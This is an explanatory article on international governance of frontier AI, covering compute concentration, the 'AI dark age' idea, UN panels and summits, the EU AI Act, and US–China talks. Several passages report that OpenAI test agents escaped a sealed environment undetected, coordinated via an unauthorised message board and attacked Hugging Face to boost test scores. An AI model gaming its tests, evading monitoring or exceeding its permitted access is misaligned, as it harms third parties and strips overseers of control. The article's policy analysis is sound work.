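# Global governance of advanced AI and the risk of an "AI dark age"

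## What is to be governed, and what an "AI dark age" would be

Global governance of advanced AI covers the treaties, institutions, shared standards and national rules that governments use to try to limit the most capable AI systems across borders. The field is young, and governments, scientists and companies still disagree about who should set the limits and whether any limit can hold once a rival ignores it. Some of them fear an "AI dark age", a loose name for a future in which divided or badly designed governance leaves AI supporting surveillance, inequality or authoritarian control for a very long time.

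Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model that led the field two years ago may be ordinary now. These systems are awkward to govern because they are general-purpose. A model that debugs programs may also find the flaw that lets a thief into a bank's network, so a regulator cannot sort models into harmless and dangerous by the uses their makers advertise.

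To train such a model, a company runs huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Engineers call the computing power compute and measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it took. Writers on governance often discuss compute because a hall full of chips needs a building, a power supply and a seller, which makes it easier to trace than an idea or a file.

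### Why a few companies in two countries build it

Money explains most of the shift in AI computing power from governments and universities to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyses 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, found that their performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. Over the same period, companies' share of total performance grew rapidly, and the share of governments and universities shrank. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It used 200,000 AI chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

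An even smaller group owns the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI also notes, so a rule for developers and a rule for data-centre owners would apply to different firms. Even fewer firms supply the chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

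Whether the technology has to be this expensive is disputed. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the "bigger-is-better" approach suits the large technology firms because they already control the data, chips, talent and routes to revenue. Some evidence suggests that smaller models can compete. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable weights) than xAI's Grok 4 but got comparable results on several benchmarks through better selection of its training data. Those benchmarks cover only some of what frontier models can do, though, and companies are still investing in scale, with Epoch AI putting capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

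The newest figures on how AI compute is divided among countries come from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. An older set of figures circulates more widely. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, gave the United States roughly 75%, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, without citing a source. The US and Chinese figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025. The EU figure resembles one in a chart by the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which puts the EU at under 5% and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The column's figures were therefore probably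 more than a year old when it appeared.

The 15% and 10% estimates use different methods, so the gap between them does not show a Chinese decline. The older estimate adds up known supercomputers, while the newer one tracks chips through trade data. Both rely on incomplete information about China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese supercomputer figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of compute) through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China has.

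The United States also leads when AI capacity is measured by electrical power instead of chips. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds that 67% of identified AI data-centre capacity was in the United States in 2024. On publicly disclosed plans, the American share would reach 73% by 2030, and China would have 2.5 gigawatts out of 48.5. Chinese firms disclose less, so the figure for China is as suspect as the others.

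China has a tenth of the compute, but independent evaluations cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) put its leading systems only months behind the strongest closed American ones in 2026. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race" and lists engineering talent and low-cost models among China's strengths. In the database of notable models that Dror Poleg charts, the two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Any limit on frontier AI therefore needs the cooperation of both governments, or has to work around one of them.

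### Why the effects cross borders

What those two countries build affects people everywhere else. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy abroad, and even a model that stays on its developer's servers can be used from most of the world. Attackers also work across borders. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?*, which reproduces part of a Guardian column, reports that apparent amateurs used AI to hack more than 100 companies in recent months, from the American tractor maker Deere to South Korean banks, for as little as $50 per successful break-in. The South Korean banks and their regulator had no say in how the developers tested the models the hackers used.

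In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large group of agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instruction) in an environment it believed to be sealed. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future, hundreds of agents escaped undetected and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, an open-source repository of AI models, to try to get better test scores. The newsletter also lists an Australian government website among the targets that AI models hacked in other incidents. The break-in made it much harder for diplomats to treat loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them, as a thought experiment. After the summer's incidents, for example, Miailhe wrote in The Korea Times that companies' evaluations of themselves would not inspire public confidence,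 and he wanted American and Chinese officials to add loss of control to talks that had centred on financial stability and misuse.

### The phrase "AI dark age"

The term "AI dark age" has no settled definition. Its most prominent use is in "A Looming AI Dark Age? There's Another Path" (Sankar, 2026), an essay published in The Free Press in November 2026 by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. RealClearPolitics linked to the essay with a two-sentence summary: AI is exposing broken institutions, and there is still time to fix them.

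Sankar clearly does not use the phrase to mean human extinction. In an interview ten weeks earlier, quoted at length in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), he said that predictions of AI ending humanity have "no rooting in a technical reality" and called the people who make them a doomsday cult.

The term "AI dark age" is too loose to test as it stands. Dividing it into fragmented rules, repression and entrenched inequality makes it more useful, because each can be assessed separately against evidence.

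Rules are fragmented when countries and companies apply different limits, or none, to the same kind of system. According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which stricter rules apply to a model. Each company chooses its own thresholds, no common benchmark exists, and Miailhe adds that companies shift the thresholds as the race intensifies. Fragmentation is a worry because a model that one country restricts can reach the public from another. It is hardly a dark age by itself, since countries have different rules on many subjects.

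Repression means that those in power use AI to watch people, control what they learn and remove the institutions that could check a government. *How AI Destroys Institutions* opens by accusing authoritarian leaders and technology oligarchs of already deploying AI to remove such institutions. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus recommends the paper in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, but he wants its title narrowed to generative AI, the current kind that produces text and images, because he does not think the claim holds for every possible design.

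Inequality becomes entrenched when those who lack compute, and the income and influence that come with it, lose any realistic way of catching up. This could happen between countries. Middle powers are countries such as Canada, India, Norway or Singapore that have economic or diplomatic weight but don't lead in frontier AI. Many of them want a say in the standards that will shape their societies but lack the computing power to build rival models. It could also happen inside a rich country, between the owners of the technology and everyone else. No one has to plan either outcome. Matthew Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* illustrates this kind of effect with the Grand Canyon, which formed because a river ran downhill and dirt was in its way.

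### P(doom) and "P(dystopia)"

Much of the public argument about AI concerns a different fear, that AI will wipe out humanity or cause some comparable catastrophe. People in the field ask one another for their P(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that this will happen. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent within thirty years. In the usual scenario, the catastrophe results from superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) acting against human interests.

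At a conference at McGill University in Montreal, Marcus proposed that people worry less about P(doom) and more about "P(dystopia)". The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who co-chaired the event, reports that Marcus had in mind governments that use AI-powered surveillance to stay in power, and that the term seems to come from a reader of Marcus's newsletter. Dystopia is a different risk from doom because people are alive and the machines may work perfectly. For example, a surveillance system that does exactly what a secret police force wants involves no loss of control.

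Zuckerman describes how the dystopia could develop, beginning with the news business. AI summaries answer readers' questions without sending them to the sites that did the reporting, so those sites lose advertising income. They respond by putting up paywalls and blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies. 60% of reputable news organisations block at least one such program, compared with fewer than 10% of misinformation sites. The models then learn from what remains. In an audit of AI answers about voting in Quebec, Aengus Bridgman of McGill found that 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from one error-filled hobbyist website. Eventually, reliable information goes to those who can pay, and the companies that decide what everyone else sees find it prudent to cooperate with whoever is in government. A government that learned to manage public knowledge this way might stay in power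 for generations, though it is harder to explain how its rule would outlast its founders.

The early links in this chain rest on measurements, but the later ones rest on conjecture. Zuckerman also considers it significant that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over extinction risk, struggled in an interview to say how AI would kill everyone, whereas a plausible dystopia is easy to describe. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because familiar steps make a story easier to tell without making it more probable. The two fears are also compatible, since a government could build a surveillance state with AI and later lose control of the AI.

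Weak and strong global governance of AI could each enable repression, and most of the dispute over governance comes from these opposing risks. If governments do little, a regime can buy or build whatever it needs to watch its own population, and no outsider has standing to object. If they create an authority that can find a hidden training run anywhere on Earth, it will need to see into data centres, track chips from owner to owner and perhaps know who is using a model and for what. A coalition of repressive states that captured the authority would gain those same powers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) describes a similar problem with individual users, arguing that a sufficiently powerful system cannot be open to all, anonymous for all and safe for all at the same time. An AI that can materially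 help someone make a pathogen should not be available to unverified strangers, so somebody has to verify its users.

### Five positions

The main proposals differ in which of these dangers they accept more of.

1. Governments should give a United Nations body the power to set standards for frontier AI and to inspect the places where companies train it.
2. Governments should agree to slow or halt the development of more capable systems, a course that Obsolete supports with a call to freeze frontier development.
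3. Countries should pool money, researchers and compute in a joint international project, which some advocates call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory.
4. The United States and its democratic allies should keep their lead, through measures such as the limits on chip exports to China that the Institute for Progress recommends, and should deter rivals from any bid for dominance.
5. No global authority should govern AI, and each country should rely on its own laws, which in many cases, as Townhall argues for the United States, already punish fraud, hacking and other misuse.

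## The bodies and agreements that exist

All five positions start from the same collection of bodies, most of which governments have set up since late 2023. Scholars of international relations call such a collection a regime complex, meaning several institutions whose work on one subject overlaps, with none in charge. Only the European Union's AI Act lets officials fine a frontier developer. The other arrangements publish evidence, hold meetings, collect promises or test the models that companies choose to hand over.

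| Body or agreement | Who belongs | What it can require | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts from all UN regions | Nothing | Demand company records |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | Nothing | Demand company records |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Nothing | Adopt binding rules |
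| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Nothing | Enforce pledges |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, in or outside Europe | Safeguards for rights and democracy | Fine companies or cover defence |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states | Documents, tests and incident reports from developers selling there | Cover military AI |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, UK and EU | Nothing | Block a release |
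| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatory countries | No known duties on developers | Bind non-members |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Warnings, on undefined terms | Check that a warning is complete |

### Scientific advice

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give governments shared evidence for their debates. The panel has a three-year remit and reviews existing research on AI outside the military field. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

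In July, the panel presented its first report. It found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

According to the report, governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The co-chairs still declined to recommend any policy, because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. That probably helps the panel keep the attention of governments that agree on little else, but it also means a government can accept every finding and do nothing. Some critics doubt the panel's independence. Tanner and colleagues list an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others whose title states that the first report does not establish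 it.

In September the panel published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A body that answers to all UN members had now recorded the episode, so small countries no longer had to rely on OpenAI's own account. But the panel has no investigators and no right to a company's logs, so it would have had little to write about if OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

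The International AI Safety Report is older and more technical. Governments commissioned it after the first AI summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs this one too. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) nominated its advisory panel. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion whose participants saw the two reports converging on the same risks, including disrupted labour markets and biosecurity. Both reports also find gaps in how risks are measured and reduced before a system's release. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the reports share a chair and draw on much of the same research.

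### Forums

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum at which all 193 member states sat alongside companies, researchers and civil society. UN Secretary-General Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in an AI debate.

Six months of consultation preceded the meeting and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. This may make it harder for the UN to set limits on frontier models, because the governments that would have to vote for those limits came to Geneva mainly to ask for access.

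The Dialogue produced a non-binding 18-page summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue's breadth gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder, with a constant pull towards the lowest common denominator. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any session after that.

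The Security Council is the only UN organ that can impose obligations on every member. On 23 September, at France's initiative, it held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council will bind frontier developers only if both countries agree. At the meeting, the White House science adviser warned against any drift towards global governance.

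A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say at what level of risk they would stop, which is one reason so many of them now have capability thresholds. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on investment and jobs, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. India hosted the next summit, called the "AI Impact Summit", in New Delhi in February 2026. The series has no permanent staff or founding treaty, so each host sets the agenda, and the agendas have moved steadily away from the dangers of the most capable models.

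Promises made at such meetings also fade without anyone cancelling them. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, runs a voluntary scheme called the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers report on how they manage risk. Officials updated it in May 2026. A month later the G7 leaders met at Évian in France, had lunch with AI executives and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the scheme.

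### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026, returned the focus to safety. Guterres asked governments there to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include independent, credible oversight.

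Guterres asked for more in some of his remarks than in others. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him calling on states to "begin discussions" on the framework. In HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, he wants them to develop it within the next year and suggests they start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Discussions could begin quickly, but agreeing on a testing regime within a year would be extraordinarily fast for the UN.

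The framework would also be less binding than the word "oversight" implies. Before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* that countries would use it as a structure for building their own safety institutions, and that it is neither a treaty nor a regulation. His focus on national institutions makes sense because high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer-security incidents and low-income countries have six. In his speech, Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), and he did not assume that one model would suit every country.

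Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, went further. She said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that a government buying an AI system should be able to switch it off as a condition of the purchase. A small state might get the second demand into a contract without waiting for a treaty, but a large developer would have little reason to agree unless other buyers asked for the same thing.

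The closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is a political appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest in poorer countries' AI capacity. Participants also suggested regional pools of shared chips. Guterres has proposed a capacity-building fund with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the declaration names no donors. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Elsewhere, 32 states and the European Commission have signed a Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models.

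Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor, whom the UN had not chosen when he set the deadline, will be responsible for meeting it. He said he would advise that person to make it a priority. The Global Dialogue's two-day session in May is the obvious place to negotiate.

### Binding law

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first AI treaty open to the whole world. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. A framework convention sets aims and procedures and leaves binding detail for later. This one requires the states that join to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to complain when AI harms their rights.

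The obligations are firmest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each member chooses how to meet the treaty's aims. The treaty does not cover national defence, and members may exempt activities that protect national security. A conference of the members reviews compliance but cannot fine anyone. The treaty therefore applies more directly to repression than to frontier training runs, but the security exemption covers much of what a repressive government would want to do.

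The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It was not yet in force at the end of 2025. The United States signed under President Biden, but signing alone does not bind a state to a treaty's terms, and the present administration's hostility to global AI rules makes American ratification very unlikely. China did not take part in the negotiations.

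The EU AI Act, by contrast, applies directly to frontier developers. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market must document how it works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

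Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American company can avoid all of this by staying out of Europe, but it would give up a market of some 450 million people, so Europe has some hold over developers based elsewhere.

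The Act has gaps. It excludes military and national-security uses, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The preamble says that the duties should not apply to a model that a developer uses purely internally, unless that use is essential to a product for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. The year's most worrying incident was close to the limit of the Act's coverage, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were under test when they escaped.

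European governments are also wary of going further. In July 2026 they postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, by 16 months. The Commission kept its powers over general-purpose models, but nobody yet knows how it will use them against a large American company that refuses to cooperate.

### Testing

Thresholds for AI models mean little unless someone measures what the models can do. Several governments have set up institutes to do this, beginning with Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2024 these two joined Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea in an international network, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The members compare methods and run joint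 tests so that their results are roughly comparable across countries.

The institutes depend on the companies' consent. CAISI has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026, which together cover most American frontier AI developers. None of the agreements lets CAISI stop a release, and a company that no longer wants to be tested can decline to renew.

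An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 made the American arrangements harder to follow. It creates a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. It also explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order never mentions testing and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. They could not tell whether the new scheme will contribute to CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. The voluntary accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September does not give CAISI a veto either.

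China is not a founding member of the network, and in July a Chinese state research academy launched its own initiative to pool evaluation methods and benchmarks. If the two groups end up measuring different things, "dangerous" could mean different things in California and Beijing, which would make an agreement with a capability threshold very difficult to write.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

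China has also proposed a permanent international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang suggested it at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, and have tentatively chosen Shanghai for its headquarters.

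Legally, it is somewhere between a proposal and a functioning organisation. The founding agreement has signatures, but in the summer officials were still saying that establishment was "accelerating". China's accompanying action plan covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. The computing and open ecosystems parts would appeal to a country with few chips of its own. Neither the agreement nor the plan obliges members to limit what their developers train.

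The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories after the second summit in June 2026. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Each of the two leading powers now has its own group of partner countries, and both groups deal mostly with who gets the technology.

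### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) reported that China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue and says its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. "SI" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the American name does not mean that the two sides agreed to negotiate about superintelligence.

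Trade officials run the dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says that China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the first round in September, and that the two countries prepared for the next through their trade consultations. This gives the dialogue senior people and a timetable, but also exposes it to quarrels over tariffs and chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

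The Shenzhen meeting produced several statements about AI but no published agreement on it. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention guardrails.

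Bessent later added that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. This could be the most valuable result of the meeting, because the UN panel, the Bridgetown summit, the Council of Europe convention and the AI Act do not cover military AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The governments have not said which decisions it covers or how either would know whether the other was complying.

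The follow-up exchange was due on 27 November, according to UDN, the only source for that date. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. It is unclear whether the delegations met or, if they did, what they settled. Bessent had said he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

The channel was the more practical half of the September deal, but its main weakness is that neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Suppose an AI agent being tested at an American company gets into the control system of a Chinese port. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to American servers and have to decide whether it came from a state, a criminal or an agent acting without human direction. A phone call from Washington could ease tensions. But American officials may consider the break-in too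 small to report, or they may not know about it, as agents can escape undetected, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

An agreed definition of what must be reported would make silence informative. If both sides had promised, for example, to report any agent's escape from a test environment within 24 hours, silence would mean either that no one had noticed an escape or that someone had broken the promise. Without a definition, silence could mean almost anything, and neither side could catch the other breaking the rule. Each side also has reasons to stay quiet, because a report reveals what its models can do and how badly its companies guard them. A government could also use the channel to falsely blame a runaway agent for an attack it had ordered.

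The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. That trigger was narrow and fairly easy to recognise, but there is no equally clear trigger for AI. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and these would probably involve three different ministries.

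Chinese commentators see the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in September in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides cannot coordinate if they define "major risk" differently. It wanted them to agree on which events to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include and what happens to a side that fails to report. By mid-November Bessent had said only that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. Public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

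Even a well-defined channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

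## The case for a UN standards and inspection body

Supporters of a United Nations body want every country, not only the United States and China, to share rules on what developers must do before they release a frontier model. Most want the body to write safety standards and check whether countries follow them, but they disagree on how far the checking should go. Some want it to collect governments' own reports, and others want it to send inspectors into data centres.

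### Why go through the UN?

AI's effects cross borders, so a country with strict laws can still be harmed by a model that a company trained and tested elsewhere. For this reason, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggests that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even at home.

A government that tightens its rules alone may lose developers to a more lenient country. Moving a frontier data centre is slow and expensive, so few companies would do it, but the threat of leaving may be enough to weaken a law. Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. If every country with serious developers adopted the same minimum standards, none of them could attract business by offering weaker ones.

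A small group of rich countries could probably write such a standard faster than the UN, but advocates of the UN object that the group would be making rules for people who had no say in them. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on African development, argues in the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) that most countries in Africa and the wider Global South consume frontier models without producing them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He also thinks that rival powers that distrust each other's laboratories and regulators could still accept common testing protocols from a universal forum. He opposes a "cumbersome world regulator" but supports measures including mandatory incident reports, safety tests that work across countries, and emergency powers to suspend a system, which he wants governments to rehearse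 before they need them.

Senior UN figures have made similar arguments. In September, the human rights chief, Volker Türk, called voluntary self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Mary Robinson, who once held Türk's job, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, write in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

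Those precedents point to different institutions, though. Nuclear inspectors visit sites and measure what is there, while the World Health Organization relies largely on governments to report their own outbreaks. Robinson has leaned towards the nuclear model. The Elders, a group of former leaders that she chaired, said in 2023 that the AI industry could not be left to regulate itself. According to the literature review *International AI Institutions*, the group wanted the UN's legal experts to draft a treaty creating an International AI Safety Agency, drawing on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspectorate.

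### The September 2026 call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, turned the argument into a diplomatic initiative on 21 September 2026. The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and South Africa. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

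1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
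3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first demand depends on the second. A company can test its own models but cannot require its competitors to test theirs, so governments would have to require testing by law. Testing before deployment may also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested when they escaped, so only the demand for incident reports would clearly have applied to them.

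The institution in the third demand could call a meeting of states when a model crosses a threshold that governments have set, but nothing in the text would let it stop the model's release. For example, governments might set a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. If an evaluator found that a new model could do this, the institution would call a meeting where states could examine the evidence and perhaps agree on safeguards.

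Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the signatories did not go that far. The phrase "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors, or only publishing a test method for others to use. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed at the launch. Most of the governments that did sign have no frontier developer to regulate, so they gave up little by signing.

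### Four bodies for different jobs

The call leaves the institution's design open, but researchers had been proposing designs since at least 2013, according to *International AI Institutions*. Most of these designs copied parts of existing organisations.

| Existing organisation | What it does | What an AI body would copy |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Reviews research for governments without prescribing policy | Shared scientific assessments of AI |
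| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets minimum safety standards that states write into their own laws | Common standards, with market access at stake for states that fall short |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear sites and keeps a reserve of reactor fuel | Inspection of large data centres, and access to technology for states that accept limits |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Assesses countries' defences against money laundering and lists the weak ones | Assessment of whether a country's AI rules work in practice |

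Ho and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, divide the work among four bodies. One of these, a Commission on Frontier AI modeled on the IPCC, would build expert agreement on risks and opportunities. The UN's scientific panel now does much of this. One difficulty is that AI has less research to draw on than climate science, where a single IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers.

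The next proposed institution is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The least intrusive monitoring would rely on countries' self-reports, as the Paris climate agreement does. A more intrusive version would review how each country regulates, as ICAO and the FATF do. The most intrusive version, closer to the IAEA, would find and inspect large data centres. The authors expect countries to find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

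A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI systems for countries that the market serves badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for poorer countries. Access to these systems could also reward states for joining the governance organisation. The IAEA's fuel bank offers a partial precedent, since a country with a reliable supply of reactor fuel has less reason to enrich uranium itself. But reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas an AI system that finds security flaws for a hospital can find them for a thief without modification. Ho and colleagues accept that the Collaborative might spread dangerous technology, and suggest it may have to exclude some states.

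Finally, an AI Safety Project, similar to CERN, would give leading researchers the compute and model access to work on safety together. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and those companies might refuse access for fear of losing their secrets.

Ho and colleagues leave open whether these should be new organisations or extensions of existing ones. Only the governance organisation would limit what developers do, and it depends on states agreeing to standards and monitoring that may hold back their own companies.

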